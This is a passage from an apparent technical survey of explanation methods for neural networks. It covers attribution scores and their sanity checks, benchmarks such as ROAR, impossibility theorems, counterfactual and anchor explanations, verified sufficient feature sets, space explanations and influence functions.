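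For long texts, the amount of computation depends on the lengths of both the input and the output. A backward pass scores every input token at once, but only for one output number, so each token in a model's answer needs a separate attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed each word of a machine translation to the words of the source sentence and needed 100 to 1,000 steps for the integral. At 300 steps per output token, a 500-token answer takes 150,000 gradient computations. One can instead explain the probability of the whole answer, but this no longer shows which input led to which word.

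Removing tokens one at a time from a 10,000-token document takes 10,000 runs, and removing a single token rarely changes the output. It makes more sense to treat whole sentences or paragraphs as the features, which LIME and SHAP both allow. Twenty paragraphs still have about a million subsets, so both methods must estimate the scores from a sample of them. Long documents also tend to repeat information. If two paragraphs both contain the date that a model gives in its answer, deleting either one alone may not change the answer. Single-paragraph occlusion then gives both a score of zero, as it does for x1 and x2.

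## What attribution scores do not establish

Some heat maps would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a bird in a photograph without a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that its output looks strikingly like the maps from some attribution methods. So a reader who sees the bird highlighted can't tell by eye whether the scores depend on what the network learned.

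### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a network's attribution maps depend on what it has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones in stages, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Their largest network, Inception v3, classifies everyday photographs, and they randomised it in 17 stages. They also used small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

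Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. The method follows the same backward pass as the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, also barely changed. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM did change.

The signed scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input lost almost all rank correlation with the original scores once the network's top layers were randomised. But many heat maps show only absolute values, and in those the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. Gradient times input multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, as does Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, so the image remains visible even if the gradients are noise.

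In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise, so it does no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of each digit. Someone who saw only one of these maps could have mistaken it for an explanation of a working classifier.

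Later work disputes how much failing a sanity check proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the results depend on the data. In a photograph of a single object, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the weights are. They therefore built images containing two things, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to recognise each. On these tasks both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failure shows insensitivity to weights for certain combinations of method and task, not for the method in general.

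The order of randomisation also matters, because the lower layers still have their trained weights while the top layers are being replaced. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output of the partly random network. Even a faithful method should then give a map that partly resembles the original.

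Passing the test proves even less. The same paper constructed uninformative maps, in which the scores of different pixels have no covariance, and these easily scored well on the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tried on images, all those that leave gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, respond to changes in the weights. Responding to such changes is a minimum requirement, which a random noise generator would also meet.

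The criticism limits the original finding but doesn't overturn it. On ordinary photographs, a guided-backpropagation map still gives almost no evidence about the weights, yet the method can do well in benchmarks. In Zimmermann and Loho's tests on VGG16, the highest score in its map fell on the object in up to 89% of cases, more often than with Integrated Gradients. A benchmark that rewards finding the object can therefore favour a method that would find it even in an untrained network.

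### Disagreement between methods

People who use several methods on the same prediction often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly meant that the methods differed in the top features, their order or their signs. Nearly all thought the raw scores weren't comparable, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of an output.

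Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. One test used a small network that predicts from seven features whether a commercial tool would rate a criminal defendant as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation between the two methods was negative for multiple defendants. For a news article classifier, they compared the top 11 words from each method. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same position in both lists. This is a strict measure, because two lists with the same words shifted by one place would score zero.

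For images, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions of a photograph, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 between the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Some of this disagreement follows from the definitions. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients measure contributions relative to a baseline. In the defendant data, the methods within each pair agreed strongly, but the gradient disagreed with both methods in the second pair. A slope and a contribution can differ and both be correct, as with the gradient and Integrated Gradients in the example network. So disagreement between two methods doesn't show that either is wrong. When two methods make similar calculations, their agreement is weak evidence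 that both are right.

Users rarely resolve the conflict on these grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7.0%. Around a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because explanations are partly meant to reveal when a network does something unexpected. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts at work, only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

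*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree, with an adjustable degree of agreement. This may make explanations less confusing, but it changes the network and gives no independent evidence that the explanations the methods agree on are faithful.

Disagreement between attribution methods also affects comparisons between networks. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three chest X-ray classifiers to nearly equal accuracy. They measured how much each network's heat maps from before the last phase of training overlapped with those from after it, using 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had more stable maps than DenseNet201, with overlaps of 0.78 and 0.70. With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed,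 with overlaps of 0.64 for InceptionV3 and 0.69 for DenseNet201. A claim that one network has more stable explanations than another needs to specify the method.

### Deleting the highest-scoring features

If attribution scores are faithful, deleting the highest-scoring features should weaken the prediction most. The simplest test deletes features from an image in order of their scores and records how fast the output falls. As with occlusion, the output may fall because the altered images are unlike the training data. In a test of this kind in Zimmermann and Loho's benchmark, random scores (3.57, where lower is better) beat Integrated Gradients, occlusion (5.21) and Grad-CAM++ (5.96). Either these three methods are worse than chance at finding the features that matter, or the test partly measures how the network responds to damaged images.

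In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a remedy called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). It computes scores for every image in the data set, replaces the highest-scoring k% of pixels with a fixed value, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network's accuracy is much lower, the replaced pixels contained information that the remaining ones did not. They repeated the training five times for each method and each value of k, so the test requires a lot of computation.

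Some popular attribution methods do badly on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation was used to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, but smoothness may explain part of its advantage, because smoothing another method's maps improved that method's results to a similar level.

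Retraining solves one problem, but it means the test now concerns a different network. Suppose x3 always equals x1 in the data, and the original network uses only x1. A correct attribution gives x1 a high score and x3 zero. If we delete x1 and retrain, the new network can use x3 instead and lose no accuracy, so ROAR counts the correct attribution as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed.

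The deletions can also leak information. If blacked-out pixels trace the outline of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise the outline. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies found problems with fixed fill-in values, which led to variants such as Remove and Debias (ROAD). *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that trends in ROAR partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the network or the explanation. It recommends reporting each map's ROAR score together with how much the map varies from pixel to pixel.

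Another kind of benchmark compares heat maps with regions that people have marked. The result can depend on how bright a pixel must be to count as highlighted. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) tested seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions. At a threshold of 0.3, a region-based method called XRAI ranked first and LIME fourth. At 0.7, LIME ranked first. Averaging over all thresholds removes this arbitrary choice, but the test still depends on the assumption that the network used the lesion.

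Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. For real networks, none of these measures can check an explanation against the true contributions, because no list of them is available.

### What complete and linear scores cannot show

Mathematical proofs can rule out some interpretations of an attribution score. One common interpretation is that the score shows how the output would change if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

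A function of one variable shows why this reading fails:

g(t) = ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − ½).

An attribution score of zero does not show that a network's output is independent of a feature. For example, the output g(t) of a network with a single feature t might rise from 0 to ½ and then fall back to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution at t = 1 to be g(1) − g(0) = 0, the same as for a constant function. Yet the slope of g at t = 1 is −1, and lowering t to 0.9 raises the output to 0.1.

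A nonzero score can have the wrong sign. The functions a·ReLU(t) − (a + 1)·ReLU(t − ½), where a can be any number, all have slope −1 at t = 1, but their attribution there is (a − 1)/2. With a = 3, the score is +1, although raising t from 1 lowers the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Choose an input x, a feature j and a distance δ, and let g0 and g1 be two possible descriptions of how the output varies while feature j stays within δ of its value. A user sees only the attribution and must decide which description is correct. The specificity of the user's decision rule is the probability of choosing g0 when g0 is correct, and its sensitivity is the probability of choosing g1 when g1 is correct. Both refer to the least favourable network that fits the description. Then, for every decision rule,

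specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1. The theorem assumes the following:

- **The method is complete and linear.** For completeness, the reference value is the output's average over a baseline distribution, which may be a single point. Linearity is needed only for a network that is a sum of functions of one feature each. Every feature must then get the score that its own function would get alone.
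- **The baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood.** Feature j can take every value in some interval that contains the neighbourhood, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of that interval more than δ away from the feature's actual value.
- **The class of models is rich enough.** For each of g0 and g1, it contains every function that follows that description when feature j is within δ of its value, whatever the other features are, and that is continuous and linear in two pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this if g0 and g1 are themselves piecewise linear.

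The proof works like the choice of *a* above. For any local behaviour and any desired score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model in the class with that behaviour and that score. Feature *j* can therefore have the same score in two models, one that follows *g*₀ and one that follows *g*₁. If the user chooses *g*₁ with probability *p* after seeing that score, the specificity is at most 1 − *p* and the sensitivity is at most *p*.

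This theorem concerns what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Surveys sometimes describe it instead as a conflict between desirable axioms. Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

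Training may seldom produce networks like those in this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by running the networks at 20 nearby values. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image tests used single pixels, so scores for larger regions might do better.

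The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Where the gradient exists, it can always distinguish sensitivity from insensitivity for small enough changes, though it may be misleading about larger ones.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and then query the network directly. To find out whether the output responds to one feature, a user can run the network at n random values of that feature within a chosen range of width δ and see whether the output ever changes. This gives no false alarms. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and that it does change by at least ε somewhere in the range. The test then detects the change with probability at least

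1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when features may matter only in combination. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. That is still feasible for many networks, and it answers the user's question.

### Rankings that change when the network is retrained

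A theorem published by Caraker and colleagues in May 2026 concerns inferences from one trained network to others trained on the same data. When features are strongly correlated, a new training run can reverse their order in a ranking by average importance, even though people often treat such rankings as findings about the data.

Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are equal in every example. A network that outputs x1 and one that outputs x2 make identical predictions on all the data, but x1 gets the higher attribution score in the first network and x2 gets it in the second. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property: for every pair of features in a correlated group, the first scores higher in some model in the class and the second scores higher in another.

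A ranking of features is faithful if it follows the scores of the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to scores adding up. No ranking can meet all three requirements if the Rashomon property holds, meaning that some models score feature x1 above x2 and others score x2 above x1. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model, so the ranking is not faithful to models with the opposite order.

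Caraker and colleagues checked the argument in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Their library contains 305 theorems, and the central one needs no axioms beyond its stated hypothesis. Writing the proofs in Lean exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. Other results in the library, such as how strongly a model favours one of two correlated features, depend on further axioms about particular kinds of model. Lean verifies that these results follow from the axioms, but not that real models satisfy those axioms.

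The central proof is four lines long, and its importance depends on how often the Rashomon property holds in practice. Caraker and colleagues argue that this property must hold when correlated features play symmetric roles in the data and a random training procedure treats them alike. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Much of their evidence comes from ensembles of decision trees, and they say the size of the effect in neural networks depends on the architecture.

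Their solution is to train many models and average the scores. They report that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of rankings flip, and features with symmetric roles tie. The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, so it can poorly describe the one network that a bank or hospital uses. A faithful score for that network is still valid no matter how much its successors differ.

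### Whether heat maps help people

A person with a heat map can still misjudge the network. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work by van der Waa and others showing that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. And when a map highlights something unexpected, such as a watermark, people can't confidently tell whether the network relies on it or the attribution method failed.

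Controlled studies give people a task with a right answer rather than asking whether they like an explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. They tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict outputs on tabular data, but there was no clear evidence that it helped with text. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

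In a larger 2022 study of image classifiers, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues found that the benefit of heat maps varied widely with the task. The maps helped people detect that a classifier relied on the background instead of the animal, but did not help them understand another classifier's mistakes on everyday photographs.

Correcting a network is a harder test than predicting its output, because the person must also know when to overrule it. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed participants an image with the network's label and asked them whether the label was right. Heat maps were no more useful than similar images from the training data. In telling dog breeds apart, people who saw heat maps and worked with the network did worse than the network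 alone. The methods' scores on automatic benchmarks correlated poorly with how well people performed using them.

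## Counterfactuals and sufficient conditions

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not distinguish the example network from x1·x2 or (x1 + x2)/2 at the input (1, 1, 1). Counterfactual explanations and sufficient conditions do distinguish them, because they describe which changes to the input alter the answer. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input for which the network gives a different answer. A sufficient condition is a set of input features that, when held fixed, keep the answer the same whatever the other features are.

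Counterfactuals and sufficient conditions both need an answer that can change, so suppose the example network answers "yes" when f(x) is at least ½ and "no" otherwise. For inputs between 0 and 1, it answers "yes" whenever x1 + x2 is at least ½. Fixing x1 at 1 is sufficient for "yes", because the sum then cannot fall below 1. The same is true of x2, but fixing x3 alone is not sufficient, because x1 and x2 could both be 0.

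A counterfactual must lower the sum from 2 to below ½. Setting x1 or x2 to 0 only lowers it to 1, so changing a single feature cannot flip the answer. The boundary point nearest to (1, 1, 1) is (¼, ¼, 1), at a Euclidean distance of about 1.06, and lowering x1 or x2 any further gives "no". In general, a counterfactual must change at least one feature in every sufficient set, so here it must change both x1 and x2.

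| Function, "yes" if at least ½ | Smallest sufficient sets at (1, 1, 1) | Nearest boundary point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | {x1} and {x2} | (¼, ¼, 1) | 1.06 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | {x1} and {x2} | (½, ½, 1) | 0.71 |
| x1·x2 | {x1, x2} | (0.71, 0.71, 1) | 0.41 |

### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people affected by automated decisions, who may have no use for a model's internal logic. They keep the network's weights fixed and look for the input x′ that solves

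min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input x. In practice, they solve for x′ repeatedly and raise λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Random starting points can lead to different solutions, and they suggest giving people several.

The choice of d matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

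where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data. A change therefore costs less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute changes also favours solutions that alter only a few features, which are easier to read.

They tried three distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average (GPA) and admission test score (LSAT). For one student with an above-average prediction, they asked what would have to differ for the prediction to be average:

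| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The unscaled distance gives an impossible GPA. The other two distances give different answers about whether the GPA has to change at all, although the network and the question are the same.

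The counterfactuals changed race to white for both Black students in the sample, which exposed the network's dependence on race, but they did not change race for the three white students. As Wachter and colleagues point out, an unchanged feature is therefore no evidence that a network ignores it.

The counterfactual for the example network also depends on the choice of distance d. If d is the unweighted sum of absolute changes, every boundary point between (½, 0, 1) and (0, ½, 1) is equally close, at 1.5. Giving changes to x1 slightly less weight leaves (0, ½, 1) as the only solution, and giving changes to x2 less weight leaves (½, 0, 1). If d is the largest change to any one feature, x3 can drop to ¼ without increasing d, so a counterfactual may alter a feature that the network doesn't use.

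### The difference from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, which is the same problem as finding a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues saw two differences between attacks and counterfactuals in practice. Attacks tend to make tiny changes to many features instead of larger changes to a few, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images.

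In *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Browne and Swift reject both as the dividing line. A list of pixel values is mathematically no different from a list of meaningful features, so they argue that the difference lies in what the features mean to people. A person can understand a changed test score but not ten thousand slightly changed pixels. The survey *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) also finds that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples involve similar optimisation problems but have different requirements for a good solution. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

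The distinction matters more to a rejected loan applicant than to someone studying the network. An adversarial example is accurate evidence about the network, because the answer does change at that input. Replacing it with a more natural-looking example hides how sensitive the network is to differences that people can't see.

### Realistic changes from generative models

Real images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and the shortest route across a decision boundary usually leaves that part. A common remedy uses a generative model g, which turns a short code z into a realistic image. The search then runs over codes instead of pixels:

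min over z′: loss(f(g(z′)), y′) + λ·d(g(z), g(z′)),

where z is the code of the original image. Other methods train the generator to take the classifier's output as an extra input, and then change that input.

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches with a new method that gradually replaces information about the old class with information about the new one. On handwritten digits, the search over codes produced the target class 83% of the time, the generator with the extra input 94% and LeapFactual 99%. LeapFactual also distorted the digits less by most of the paper's measures.

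LeapFactual argues that a search over codes tends to stop just past the boundary the network has learned, where an image classified as a 6 may not look like one. Its method therefore includes an optional step that keeps adding features of the new class. Adding ordinary counterfactuals to the training set of a galaxy classifier lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding those made with the extra step raised it to 82.4%. But the extra changes are poor evidence about the original classifier, because it may have switched its answer before they were made.

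*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) describes a counterfactual method up to 2,000 times faster than the previous best. The method moves an image's representation along one direction at a time, and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, draws the result. One photograph can yield several counterfactuals, such as one that changes hair colour and another that changes make-up. The researchers then run each new image through the real classifier to check that its answer changes.

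This method showed that a classifier separating freight cars from passenger cars relied on rail tracks. Retraining the classifier to avoid this shortcut raised its average accuracy across groups of images with and without the shortcut from 96.4% to 97.2%. Each flip in the prediction can be trusted because it is checked on the real classifier. However, the check cannot reveal a shortcut that the generator cannot produce, because the generator determines which changes are tested.

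Counterfactuals also depend on details of training that accuracy doesn't reveal. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) searched for counterfactuals among networks' internal representations, with a limit on distance and number of steps. For two networks that classify digits, with accuracies only 0.01 apart, the search's success rates differed by 65 percentage points. Part of this gap may reflect the scale of the representations, since the same distance limit applied to both networks. But success rates also varied substantially when they kept the representation fixed and retrained only the final linear classifier from new random weights.

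### Anchors: sufficient with high probability

A sufficient condition states an invariance directly, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, allow that invariance to have a few exceptions. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'". Let D be a distribution of altered copies of the input, and D(z | A) the same distribution restricted to copies z that satisfy the rule A. The precision of A is the probability that the model's answer stays the same:

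prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D(z | A).

The method can only estimate this probability from a finite sample, so it guarantees that prec(A) is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. Among the rules that meet this condition, they prefer the one with the largest coverage, the share of copies from D that satisfy it.

The search starts from a rule with no conditions and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most precise candidates, drawing more samples when it has too few to identify the best candidates. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

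Suppose D draws inputs to the example network uniformly between 0 and 1. The rule with no conditions has 87.5% precision, which is too low. The rule "x1 is at least ¼" has 95.8% precision and 75% coverage, so it can serve as an anchor. But the input (¼, 0.2, 1) satisfies this rule and gets the answer "no". A rule about x1 with no exceptions must require x1 to be at least ½, which reduces coverage to 50%.

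Anchors helped people predict a model's behaviour in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted outputs on new cases only when they felt very confident. After one explanation of a model that predicts income, students who saw an anchor got 100% of their predictions right, compared with 68% for those who saw a LIME explanation. However, they made predictions in only 43% of cases with an anchor, compared with 89% with LIME. After two explanations, accuracy on the same data was slightly higher with LIME, at 90% compared with 87% for anchors.

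The guarantee holds only for the chosen D. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the patches named in the rule and cover the rest with another picture. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper on this idea, they found patches of a zebra photograph for which the classifier still answered "zebra" about 95% of the time, even though the patches did not include the head or all four legs. This is a surprising fact about the classifier, but the test images look nothing like photographs. *GANchors* (2019) uses a generative model to supply more realistic images, and a rule that passes with one set of images may fail with the other.

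Anchors become too specific to be useful near a decision boundary. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of his twelve recorded features.

### Minimal sufficient sets with an exact guarantee

Logic-based methods look for a set of features S such that every input in a stated domain that agrees with x on S gets the same answer as x, without exception. Such a set is an abductive explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls the set minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no smaller set works.

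The usual algorithm starts with all features fixed and frees them one by one. Each time, a program called a verifier checks whether any values of the freed features could change the answer. If so, the algorithm fixes the latest feature again. On the example network at (1, 1, 1), it frees x1, finds that it cannot also free x2, and then frees x3, so it returns {x2}. If it tries x2 first, it returns {x1}. A reader who sees only one of these sets could wrongly conclude that the other feature doesn't matter.

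The algorithm cannot save time by testing each feature separately and freeing all those that pass. In the example, x1 and x2 would each pass, but freeing both allows (0, 0, 1), where the answer is "no". Boumazouza and colleagues describe such features as "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". They also point out that choosing a good order for the features is circular, because it requires knowing which ones matter, and the explanation is supposed to reveal that.

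The stated domain can change the result as much as the order does. Many methods let each feature move by at most ε from its original value. In the example network, if ε is ¾ or less, x1 + x2 stays at ½ or more and the answer cannot change, so the empty set is sufficient. For any larger ε, the explanation must include x1 or x2.

For large image classifiers, a test that needs less computation is to replace all the other pixels with one fixed value and check whether the class stays the same. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) builds on this test, and its method takes about six seconds per image for ResNet50, a standard network for photographs. Passing this test is much weaker than an exact guarantee. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the class "ladybug", but restoring at most 20 more pixels changed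 the class to a newt.

### How solvers verify a set, and the cost

A verifier computes bounds on the network's output over all allowed inputs. To check that x1 = 1 is sufficient in the example network, it lets x2 and x3 range from 0 to 1. The sum entering the first hidden unit is 1 + x2, which is between 1 and 2, and the sum entering the second is x2, which is between 0 and 1. If the verifier treats the units separately, it can conclude only that the output is at least 1 − 1 = 0, which doesn't rule out "no". Linear bounds express both sums in terms of x2. Since neither sum is negative, each ReLU leaves its sum unchanged and the output is (1 + x2) − x2 = 1, which proves that x1 = 1 is sufficient.

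When a ReLU's input could have either sign, the verifier can split the problem into two cases and bound each one. With n such units there may be 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers usually have a time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that the exact method is hard to scale beyond networks with tens of ReLUs or few inputs.

They tested a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. The standard algorithm keeps a pixel in the explanation whenever the verifier runs out of time, and for one digit the resulting explanation covered a large part of the image. Their alternative separates the pixels for which the verifier found a change that flips the answer from those it could not resolve. The pixels with a known flip covered only a small area and pointed to a recognisable change of digit. A pixel may be unresolved only because of the verifier's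 limits, so it is not necessarily important.

Boumazouza and colleagues instead use fast linear bounds to free many pixels at once. The guarantee still holds, but loose bounds can leave unnecessary pixels in the explanation. Their method produced the first such approximate explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

Finding a minimum set is even harder. It requires deciding whether some set of a given size works for all values of the remaining features, which is a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) concludes that an efficient exact method for general networks is unlikely and that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art models. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces verifier calls to a logarithmic number, but only for models that add up the outputs of separate networks, each with one input feature.

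### Space explanations

An explanation that fixes features at their exact values covers a very thin region of the input space. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, November 2025) generalised such explanations to any formula over the inputs that guarantees a given class. For the example network, x1 = 1 guarantees "yes", and x1 ≥ ½ does so for more inputs. The formula x1 + x2 ≥ ½ covers every "yes" input and relates the two features, which a list of fixed values cannot do.

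They find these formulas by Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. For the example network, the solver receives two formulas:

- A states that the input is (1, 1, 1).
- B encodes the network and the allowed input ranges, and states that the answer is "no".

A and B contradict each other, and the solver extracts a third formula from its proof of the contradiction. This formula follows from A, contradicts B and uses only the variables that A and B share, which are the input features. Every allowed input that satisfies it must therefore get the answer "yes".

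This takes one solver call, whereas the feature-by-feature algorithm needs one per feature. With one of their five interpolation settings, Labbaf and colleagues got these averages:

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Seconds per explanation | Inequalities and equalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 0.04 | 51 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 40, in three layers | 0.30 | 46 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 10.4 | 209 |

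A person can hardly read 209 conditions on 784 pixels, even if they are provably correct. Removing every unnecessary condition reduced the heart attack formulas from 51 conditions to about 6 and took 8 seconds per formula. For the other two networks, this step exceeded the limit of two hours per data set. Running time rose slightly with image size and more steeply with the number of layers. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to let users also specify configurations of internal neurons.

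Like counterfactuals and minimal sets, space explanations are not unique. On all three tasks, one interpolation setting returned only the original input, while another returned formulas with about 67,000 conditions for the digits. Different settings often produced overlapping regions, neither containing the other, and each region had a valid proof.

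## Explaining a prediction by training examples

Training-data attribution considers changes to the training data, rather than to the input as in a counterfactual explanation. It scores each training example by estimating how a prediction would differ if the network had been trained without it. Measuring this difference directly means deleting the example, retraining and comparing predictions. That takes one training run per example, so most methods approximate the difference instead.

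### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, or error, on example z of a network with weights θ, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the average loss over n training examples. At this minimum the gradient of the average loss is zero. If z gets a little extra weight ε in the average, its own gradient adds a push of ε∇L(z, θ̂), and the weights move until the other examples balance it. To a first approximation they move by −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The loss on a test example therefore changes at the rate

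I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Both gradients are with respect to the weights. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I/n.

The training gradient, on the right, gives the direction and strength of z's push on the weights. It is zero for an example that the network fits perfectly and tends to be large for outliers. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights. The change is small in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold the weights in place, and large where the loss is nearly flat. The test gradient then measures how much this change affects the prediction being explained.

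Leaving out the curvature term, H⁻¹, can reverse the sign of a score. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to improve the classifier's prediction on a test image of a 7, but many of them actually made it worse.

### A regression with three points

For example, we can fit the model y = θx to the training points (x, y) = (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 5), using the loss ½(θx − y)². The best slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 12/6 = 2, and the Hessian of the average loss is 6/3 = 2. At the test point (1, 3), the loss is ½ and its gradient is −1.

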